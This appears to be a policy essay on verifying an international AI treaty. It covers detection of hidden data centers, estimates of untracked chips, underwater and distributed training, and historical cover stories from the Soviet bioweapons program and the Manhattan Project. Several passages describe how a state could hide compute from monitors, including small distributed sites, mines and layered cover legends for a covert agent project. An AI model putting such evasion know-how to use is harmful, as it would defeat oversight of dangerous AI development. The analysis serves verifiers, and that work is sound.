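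Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size quite closely. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and the efficiency of available chips to put one Nebraska data center at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW. Epoch AI says Google DeepMind probably uses the chips, but it marks that answer as speculative even though Google made no attempt to hide the site.

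Other sensors are better at confirming a suspected site than at searching a country for one. Seismic instruments can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery underground, but only if they are placed near the site. Monitoring network traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### A threshold that rests on four small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can mostly detect sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their evidence for the threshold is a single test, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, of a classifier that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. The classifier recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest is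 labeled a university cluster.

Four sites are a very small sample. A program that could find 40 percent of small data centers would still miss four in a row about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true limit could be anywhere in that range. The cooling equipment gives an independent reason to expect detection to become difficult around 5 to 10 MW, which makes the threshold more believable than the test alone would. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a bigger effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

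A nationwide search would also produce false alarms, as checks on coding projects do. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms.

The threshold will also shift as chips improve, because cooling equipment reveals only how much power a site uses, and better chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in 2028. The site now needs about 1.2 kW for each H100-equivalent and would then need about 0.44 kW. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents, so a verifier who was no better at spotting cooling towers would miss sites with more than twice the computing capacity of those missed today.

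Clymer's program looked at data centers in plain view. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if a state actively hides a site, nobody can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied active concealment. Teague and colleagues consider disused mines and ordinary industrial buildings the most likely hiding places. Digging at a mine can pass for mining, and deliveries and workers are normal at an industrial building.

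A declared data center could also hide an undeclared one, because observers expect it to give off heat. Baker and colleagues suggest checking such buildings for hidden rooms and using security cameras to make sure no chips leave. They also point out that a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, so its suppliers' records might reveal a site that satellites miss.

### Three estimates of the hidden chips

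Besides finding buildings, another way to look for hidden computing power is to count the chips that manufacturers have made and subtract those whose owners or locations are known. Three groups' published figures range from ten thousand to several million, partly because they measure different things.

The largest figure comes from Epoch AI's records of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Most of these chips are probably in lawful use at firms too small for Epoch AI to list. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest possible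 hidden cluster.

A chip's owner can also be known when its location is not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about three million chips, only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites, and a government with access to company records would do better.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers helped write the draft treaty, published a much lower figure. One of those researchers guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the treaty, but said that nobody knows. The researcher assumed that governments would search hard for existing chips and track every new one from the factory. Some chips would still escape monitoring, perhaps because their owners hid them before the treaty began or built a cluster from gaming hardware.

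The third estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which earlier wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because giant data centers are hard to hide and the other chips can be traced through sales records.

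A supplement to the scenario models a competent Chinese covert project that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement. It gives an 80 percent range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent for the share of the world's AI computing power that the project could obtain without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and builds its site under a hydroelectric dam.

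Much of the gap between the last two estimates comes from the number of chips they start with. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029, roughly ten times Epoch AI's count of chips. If China diverted 0.1 to 1.4 percent of today's 20.2 million chips, it would have 20,000 to 280,000, well within MIRI's range. The comparison is rough because a chip and an H100-equivalent are different units, but it suggests that the two groups have similar views of how much a determined state could hide.

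The figures differ more in the reasoning behind them. MIRI's is one researcher's judgment of how much would go undetected, whether by design or by accident. The scenario covers one state that has a year's warning and hides chips on purpose. Epoch AI's figure of 4.5 million unattributed chips measures how much outsiders can learn without any government's help, not how much is concealed. Some of those chips have presumably passed through smuggling networks like the one alleged in the Supermicro case.

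MIRI expects the hidden stock of chips to shrink, because chips wear out and a covert project could not easily replace them. MIRI knows of no good estimate of the failure rate, but if 10 percent failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Meanwhile, better algorithms could make each surviving chip more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. The draft treaty would also try to stop research on these algorithms, so its restrictions on chips and research depend on each other.

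The AI Futures Project finds its numbers somewhat reassuring, since a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would progress slowly compared with rivals that have about a hundred million for research. Slow progress is a disadvantage in a race to superintelligence, but a rule against agents is easier to break because developers already know how to build them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft treaty's limit on training runs in less than an hour and a half. Even 10,000, the bottom of MIRI's range, would need only three days.

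### Data centers under the sea

Baker and colleagues list underwater data centers among the sites that would be hard to find in a search. A few have been built. Microsoft sank a steel capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in 2018 and raised it two years later. Fewer than one percent of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to dislodge cables. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off the island of Hainan.

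Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW of power and 75 to 100 capsules, each more powerful than any fully submerged one that outsiders have confirmed exists. Undersea cables already carry several times that much power, so electricity would not be the obstacle, and the sea would provide the cooling.

Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If the failure rate rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part and plugging it back in, or by cleaning an optical connector, which they cannot do in a sealed capsule on the seabed. The operator would have to install many spares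 and accept long delays.

Whether the warm water would show up on a thermal satellite image depends on how quickly the current carries it away. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming as

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing).

A 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide would warm the passing seawater by about 0.3 °C if a current of 0.17 meters per second mixed the heat through the top 10 meters, because each cubic meter of seawater needs about 4 million joules to warm by one degree. Currents off most coasts are faster, which would make the rise smaller, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so analysts would probably not notice the heat. In a lake with almost no current, a 150 MW cluster could warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 °C. Thermal images are therefore useful mainly for checking lakes and sheltered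 inlets.

Microphones would work slightly better. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor in the water might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But a country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so a rival would probably have to plant sensors inside it. Wind farms, ships and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so confirming that the source was a data center would probably take an underwater drone with sonar, which the host could hear coming. Teague and colleagues suggest writing seabed sensors and drone surveys into the agreement, since a state that rejected them would draw suspicion.

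Construction is the easiest stage to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and analysts can use radar satellites to find ships that switch theirs off. Few shipyards can build large pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those too. A cable laid before the agreement began, or one that looked like part of a wind farm, might escape notice, but repair ships would have to keep returning to the same spot.

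Teague and colleagues conclude that the sea is a much less likely hiding place than a mine or a factory building. Their argument is strongest for big clusters, which need the most cable and repairs. A capsule like Microsoft's, which drew 240 kilowatts, could power perhaps 200 H100s, three times as many chips as Surge AI used for its agent training. But 200 chips would also fit in two shipping containers on land, where technicians could reach them, so a small project would have little reason to put its chips underwater.

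### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could also split a large training run among sites that are each too small to notice. In a large run, each group of chips usually works on different examples and calculates how the model should change. The groups then combine their changes before continuing. In ordinary training they do this every few seconds, which requires very fast connections. This is the main reason developers put all the chips in one place.

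A model with 80 billion parameters, the size of Alibaba's coding model, takes up 160 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 21 minutes, which is far too slow if it has to happen every few seconds. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to send less data, or to send it less often. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had made such training about 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. A hundredfold saving would cut the 21 minutes to about 13 seconds.

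Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. They argue that a state determined to break an agreement could afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out on the grid. Clymer's program also had no examples of sites that size. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Tracking would also spare verifiers from inspecting ordinary data centers, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of the industry's electricity use at the time.

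The draft treaty deals with small sites by requiring owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It counts chips in different places as one cluster if their owner uses them together, so spreading a run out would be illegal. But someone who found one small site might not be able to tell that it was part of a larger network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks based on published experiments. The simulation led the institute to tighten the definition.

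The new version also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The old limit allowed slower chips with plenty of memory. By Epoch AI's conversion, 50 of Nvidia's older A100s have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s, but they can hold 4,000 gigabytes. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many sites.

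The number of sites matters because people have to maintain them. MIRI expects that a network large enough to train a leading model would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If the chance of someone exposing a given site in a year were only 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 10,000 sites would be exposed that year would be 63 percent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Scher and Thiergart's 20 larger sites would each employ more people and be easier to see from above, but even with an annual risk of 1 percent per site, the total would be only 18 percent. The registration limit therefore helps mainly by pushing a covert project toward many tiny sites, which it does only if the verifier can also find the bigger ones.

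Finding one site would not necessarily expose the whole network, although inspectors might find evidence in its equipment that leads to other sites. MIRI judges it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. That seems right for a project that trains a leading model from scratch, but it is less convincing for one that trains a published model to be an agent. A run the size of Surge AI's would use four times as many chips as the registration limit allows, but it would draw less than 100 kilowatts and need at most a few technicians. Satellites would not help find it, so a verifier would have to rely on sales records or on someone who knew about the project.

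## Civilian institutes as cover in the Soviet biological weapons program

A project that needs only a few dozen chips could be hidden inside an institution with lawful reasons to own thousands, such as a university or an AI company. Similarly, from the early 1970s until 1992, the Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program in institutes that also did civilian work. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not show what the people inside were trying to make.

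The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs as weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program.

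### A drug agency with forty sites

Much of the expansion went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency for drugs and vaccines. It was created under a top-secret edict and began work in about 1973. A second edict, in 1974, set up a program to apply biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). This program gave the country a real reason to build biotechnology institutes.

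Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the fullest history of the program (2012). They interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists (FAS, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). The most detailed account by a participant is *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. He and Handelman put the whole program at more than 60,000 people in the late 1980s, with about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. The agency had about 40 facilities in 15 cities. About a dozen did only weapons work, and many others did both military and civilian work. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for Biopreparat and three ministries together, so the extent of the network is uncertain. He also found no evidence for the germ-carrying intercontinental missiles that Alibek describes, but the two accounts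 largely agree on how the cover worked.

| Biopreparat site | Main work for the program | Open to Western visitors in January 1991? |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Bacteria | Yes |
| Vector, in Siberia | Viruses | Yes |
| Leningrad | Equipment and formulations | Yes |
| Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Immunology | Yes |
| Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan | Development and production | No |
| Omutninsk, in western Russia | Production and training | No |

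### Three explanations for the same laboratory

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend", and each Biopreparat institute had two. CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland, describes them in a presentation of the 2012 history. The open legend, for local people, was that the institute did civilian work. The closed legend, for people who had seen too much to believe the open one, was that the institute was developing defenses against germ warfare. Only people with a special "F" clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

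Omutninsk's open legend, its public cover story, was partly true. The plant officially made pesticides and other farm chemicals, and it did grow harmless bacteria for pesticides in giant vats. More than ten thousand people lived and worked there, children played in the compound, and the guards at the gate never wore uniforms. Young officers such as Alibek, who arrived in 1975, learned to run the vats for weapons work alongside factory workers who didn't know why they were being trained. Iraq, by contrast, had no real product to support its claim that Al Hakam made animal feed.

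The closed legend was also based on a real program. The health ministry ran a network of anti-plague institutes that protected the country from dangerous diseases and, under the code name Problem 5, worked on defense against biological attack. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how Biopreparat claimed the same purpose. Regional officials who asked what a local institute was doing were told that its work was defensive and therefore secret. This explained both the fences and the germs, and it discouraged further questions.

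New staff also heard a version of the closed legend. At Omutninsk, Alibek signed forms stating that the research was defensive. A KGB officer then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons and that the Americans, who had also signed it, were lying. The conversation took five minutes, and nobody officially raised the ethics of the work with him again. Other Biopreparat scientists say they never heard about the treaty.

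People who weren't cleared to know the program's purpose could still guess it. Zilinskas believes that most of the scientists and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work, but Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought that only a child could have failed to understand it. Alibek's fellow trainees certainly suspected. They argued about it in the town's only restaurant, and one of them asked how doctors could do such things. None of them left the program. The first major defector came 16 years after Biopreparat began work. If it had employed 30,000 people throughout, that would be one major defector in 480,000 working years. Employees of an AI company in an open country would probably be less discreet, but a verifier shouldn't assume that someone will talk just because many people know.

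### What the scientists published

Scientists at the anti-plague institutes could publish some of their work, and a foreign reader would have found studies of dangerous microbes by people whose job was to prevent epidemics. The institutes also had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the defense ministry. Military analysts followed all the institutes' research projects and asked for whatever looked useful. KGB officers once broke into a Rostov scientist's office safe and took his handwritten notes on the genetics of the plague bacterium. Except possibly for some directors, the scientists did not know about the offensive program that was using their results.

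It is unclear whether anyone planned these publications as cover, but they helped make the institutes look normal. Some authors also had two purposes. *Return to Obolensk* describes Domaradskij as solving genetic puzzles about plague both for their own sake and for the Soviet military. He insisted that he had created "strains, not weapons". Reading only the scientific work of such an author would not reveal his work for the military.

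The treaty allowed defensive research, so Zilinskas would have expected Soviet journals to describe some of it. Some of the published work would have counted as defensive, but Soviet scientists never identified it that way. A careful reader might have noticed the omission. Missing papers would be a weaker clue in AI, because companies routinely withhold results to protect trade secrets.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

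In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. The source was Compound 19, a military laboratory that did not belong to Biopreparat. A Russian-language newspaper in West Germany printed the first rumors that October. American analysts then rechecked their satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, as well as a visit by the defense minister. The National Security Archive, a Washington publisher of declassified documents, has collected the American reports.

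Soviet officials said people had eaten tainted meat. The story was believable because anthrax was endemic in the region. The CIA rejected it but asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime campaigner against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agency's account, which relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Meselson had also helped to discredit an American accusation that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible".

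Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992 and 1993. Tissue from the victims showed that they had inhaled the spores. His team then worked out where the victims had been and compared this with wind records. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19, which tainted meat could hardly explain. He published the result in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

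American analysts had been right about the leak, but they wrongly assumed that some victims had later eaten contaminated beef. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, and the analysts thought inhaled anthrax killed too quickly to explain that. Forgotten studies from the 1950s showed that symptoms could take weeks to appear. The leak alone did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson estimated that the compound had released no more than a gram of spores, which was consistent with lawful defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have released pounds. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause.

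### What Pasechnik's defection changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989. According to The Guardian (2001), the defense ministry had offered him a laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to let Soviet microbiology compete with the West. Officially, the laboratory worked on vaccines and crop protection. He realized that it was for biological weapons only after it was running.

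Satellite images and the outbreak had each allowed an innocent explanation, but Pasechnik could say what his own institute was for and how it fitted into a larger network. The United States and Britain protested to Moscow in the first half of 1990, and their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) released internal records in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up. When Alibek brought the foreign ministry a draft reply, Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

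Under an agreement reached that autumn, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek, whose memoir gives the hosts' side, helped choose the sites and escorted the visitors. The defense ministry refused to open any of its laboratories. Biopreparat ruled out Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk, where the large fermenters would have revealed the program, and chose sites where civilian or defensive work could explain most of what the visitors saw. Staff disinfected the laboratories at Obolensk and Vector beforehand. The hosts also used up time with long speeches and lunches.

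At Obolensk, Chris Davis, who led the British group, asked to enter a building he had found on a map. The room he wanted to see was dark, and a guide tried to take away his flashlight. When Davis used it, he saw dents in the walls and said that someone had set off explosives there. The guide blamed workmen's hammers, forgetting the prepared answer that the institute tested aerosols to learn how to protect soldiers. That answer would have been much harder to disprove, because defensive tests were lawful.

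The other visits were similar. Vector had fermenters larger than any Western drug company would use to make vaccines, but its staff kept the visitors on the ground floor, below the smallpox and Ebola laboratories. When the visitors asked to take air samples and swabs, Alibek said he had no authority to let samples leave the country but they could wait while he asked for permission, so they gave up. In Leningrad they noticed a powerful milling machine, which a deputy director said was used to mill salt.

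Davis told Alibek over dinner that the group did not believe a word of it. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors had become suspicious but could prove nothing. The Spectator (1993) reported that Russia declared to the United Nations in 1992 that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, the home of Vector. The experts had therefore visited three of the institutes where this research took place, but without samples, free choice of sites or a witness on the staff, they could not show what the equipment was for.

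### What real civilian work costs the hider

A cover that produces real goods can withstand a visit, a neighbor's question and a look at the accounts, but it also takes up staff and equipment. Estimates of how much vary widely for Biopreparat. CISSM puts civilian work at 15 percent, while FAS's *Biopreparat* describes a staff split about evenly between weapons and cures. At 15 percent, every 100 hours of secret work would require about 18 hours of civilian work (15 ÷ 85), compared with about 100 hours at an even split. The difference may be partly a matter of definition, because FAS's count of cures includes work on antidotes, which a weapons program also needs.

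Equipment imposes a stricter limit than staff. A vat growing bacteria for pesticide cannot grow anthrax at the same time, and the slightest contamination ruins a batch. The Soviet Union therefore kept plants in reserve. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight that could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Until the order came, these plants could make ordinary products. That left inspectors less to find, but it also meant that much of the program was the capacity to make weapons rather than a stock of them.

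The overlap between civilian and weapons research made it difficult to tell when the weapons work had stopped. In May 1990 Gorbachev signed a decree that Alibek had drafted to end Biopreparat's offensive role. Someone had added a paragraph telling the agency to keep its facilities ready for further production. Alibek used the part he had written to have a test chamber at Stepnogorsk demolished and some of Vector's largest buildings converted to civilian use. Meanwhile, Vector kept constructing a new building for growing dangerous viruses, and a colleague of Alibek's authorized railcars for mobile production plants. An inspector who saw only the conversions would have reported progress toward ending the offensive program.

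### Universities, national laboratories and AI companies

A covert agent project could use the same layers of explanation. The public might hear that a university group was building a research assistant. Colleagues who noticed training on bank accounts and email might hear that the group was studying how to defend against hostile agents, which would also explain the secrecy. Only a few people would know of the plan to use the agent. Contractors who wrote the training tasks could believe either story, but the engineers who read the transcripts would be harder to fool.

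The claim that a project is defensive would be strongest if the rule exempted research. Regulators would have good reason to exempt some research, because somebody has to study dangerous AI agents to learn how to stop them. But the Biological Weapons Convention shows how useful such an exemption is to a cheat. A license that named the people, chips and purpose of each defensive project would at least give inspectors something to compare with what they found.

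Chips are easier to share than fermenters because they don't need cleaning between uses. A university cluster can run a physics simulation in the morning and train an agent in the afternoon. A 64-chip run like Surge AI's would use 6.4 percent of a 1,000-chip cluster. However, the software that assigns jobs to chips records who used them and when, and other researchers waiting for their turn may notice the delay. Skilled staff are harder to share, because a company's public products should improve more slowly if its best engineers spend half their time on a hidden agent.

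Military use of civilian AI is already common and partly public. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Military units asked for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies, for tasks including translation, cyberattacks and controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 one military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, just few enough to avoid registration under the draft treaty. It wanted them to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another unit wanted access to Nvidia chips through an outside provider.

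These documents show that the military wants civilian models and chips, but not that DeepSeek or Alibaba is a front or trained a model for a secret military purpose. They record requests, not deliveries, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess how many American chips the military uses. Many of the documents require Chinese technology. The military also advertised these purchases openly, which a covert project presumably would not do. A military unit could adapt a downloadable Alibaba model without telling the company, much as the Soviet military took strains and results from anti-plague scientists.

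Soviet suspicions of the United States show how easily an observer can misread such overlap. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969 and began turning the laboratories over to cancer research. Soviet officials visited in 1972, when the conversion had barely begun and one building still looked much as the army had left it. They complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet intelligence also tended to exaggerate American threats. Zilinskas describes a theory, which Russian officials still use, that the Americans had moved the weapons work to universities and private companies. Before a return visit in December 1991, a military intelligence officer showed Alibek's delegation satellite photographs of a round building in Maryland that looked like a test chamber. Biopreparat's director told one member of the delegation to come back with evidence of American weapons, whatever he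 saw.

A verifier can therefore use links to the military to decide where to ask questions, but better evidence is anything the civilian purpose cannot explain, such as Vector's oversized fermenters. At an AI laboratory, that might be training tasks that don't fit the project, or a model that the laboratory's own researchers are not allowed to use. Inspectors would also need the right to take samples, which Alibek denied his visitors. For AI, the samples would be training records and copies of the model.

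## What compartments cost, from the Manhattan Project to China's lithography project

Vector officially told almost none of its employees that it was developing weapons. Security officers call this compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for their own part of a project. A worker who knows one part can betray only that part, and can answer an inspector honestly without revealing the rest. But people who don't know what their work is for may do it badly. This can delay the project, which gives a verifier more time to find the traces it leaves.

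### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in September 1942. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. In his memoirs he claimed that this made the project more efficient as well as more secure, because it made people "stick to their knitting".

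He had a point about repetitive work. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs to run the calutrons, the uranium-enriching machines that Iraq later copied. Most didn't know what the machines produced. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge of the district, recalled a contest in which the women outproduced the physicists who had developed the calutrons, because the physicists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

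Designing the bomb was different, because nobody could tell in advance which problems were connected. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss one another's work and attend a weekly colloquium. In exchange, the army isolated the whole laboratory on a fenced mesa. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how censors read the mail and sent back letters that mentioned censorship, because they worried that anyone who intercepted one would learn there was something to censor.

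The open discussions also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division who spied for the Soviet Union. He passed on details of the bomb's design that stricter compartments might have kept from him.

### Three problems in nine months

Some people at Los Alamos still didn't know what their work was for. The laboratory used IBM punch-card machines to calculate how a bomb would explode, and many of the operators were young soldiers the army had picked for their engineering ability. They punched and sorted numbers that meant nothing to them. By Feynman's account, the group finished three problems in its first nine months.

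Feynman then took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to explain what the numbers were for. The operators started working nights without supervision and invented better procedures. They finished nine problems in three months:

(9 problems ÷ 3 months) ÷ (3 problems ÷ 9 months) = 9 times as fast.

Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, broadly confirms the speedup. The group went from solving less than one problem a month to solving 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. But other things had changed too. IBM had delivered special machines that could multiply three numbers at once, two of which could also divide. Stanley Frankel, the previous supervisor, had become absorbed in playing with the machines and moved to another group. Above all, the operators had begun running up to three problems at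 a time, on cards of different colors, so fewer machines stood idle. If that alone tripled output, everything else accounts for only a threefold improvement.

The dates give the explanation some support. The new machines were in use by November 1944 and Frankel left in January 1945, yet the group completed nothing in March. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave his talk in April, just before output jumped. But the first bomb test was due that summer, and the group would have hurried to meet that deadline anyway.

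Understanding the calculation may also partly explain the colored cards, because operators who understood it were better placed to improve it. They later noticed that a wrong number spoiled only the neighboring cards at first and spread a little further with each cycle. They therefore recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the error while the full deck of 50 kept running, then put the corrected cards back. Still, this was one group with nothing to compare it with, so ninefold is better read as an upper limit on how much ignorance slowed the work than as an estimate.

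Elsewhere, ignorance was dangerous. Oak Ridge's staff did not know how a bomb worked, and the army wanted to keep it that way. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The army had assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold enough uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount in solution could start a deadly reaction.

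Feynman inspected the plant and found it worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stock of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Each stock might have been safe alone, but neutrons could pass between them. The local colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant safety rules without explaining them. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules without understanding them, and after five minutes the colonel agreed to let him explain them. The plant's engineers then began making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

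Some of the problems compartments caused were trivial. Archer notes that IBM could not send anyone to assemble its machines because the army would not say where the machines were going. The army found that it had already drafted IBM's best repairman, who reached Los Alamos three days after the machines.

### Wartime patents

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), Daniel Gross measured the typical effects of one kind of secrecy across American industry, which stories from one laboratory can't show. From July 1940, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and canceled nearly all those still in force on November 30, 1945.

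That common end date made the study possible, because an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and filing year, and checked whether the gap in later citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Patent examiners rather than inventors chose most of the citations in this period, so the citations show that later inventions were related to the earlier patent, but not that their inventors had read it.

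| Effect of secrecy | Owners without a wartime research contract | Owners with one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone later cited a secret patent, filed in 1945 instead of 1940 | 13 percentage points higher | No detectable difference |
| Chance of patenting in the same field in 1946–50, for each extra 10 percent of wartime filings there under secrecy orders | 4 percentage points lower | No detectable difference |

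Longer secrecy therefore meant fewer related inventions, mainly among patents filed three or four years later. The gap then faded, and Gross describes it as a lost generation of follow-on work. Secrecy also meant fewer products. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the sales catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

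The contractors are the most relevant group for a study of covert projects because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it for the war. Gross found no detectable loss of citations for them, which fits the idea that secrecy does little harm when the people who need the information can get it. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of being able to share. The study also measures secrecy toward outsiders, not limits on what colleagues can share with each other, and it leaves out the Manhattan Project's own patents.

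### What secrecy did to biological weapons programs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines compartments within projects. It compares the American and Soviet biological weapons programs with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, partly through interviews with former weapons scientists. She argues that materials and published papers are easier to get than the skill to use them. Much of that skill is tacit, meaning that it can't be fully written down and people learn it by working beside someone who has it. Some of it exists only in a team, where no single member knows the whole procedure.

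A covert program has to restrict the contact through which people pick up such skills. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Lynn Eden summarizes the Soviet case in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a collection of reviews of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Secrecy, along with central planning, shortages and political interference, led staff to focus on following the correct procedure and sometimes to fake results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion over sixty years, yet its work on genetically engineered germs never got past the exploratory stage.

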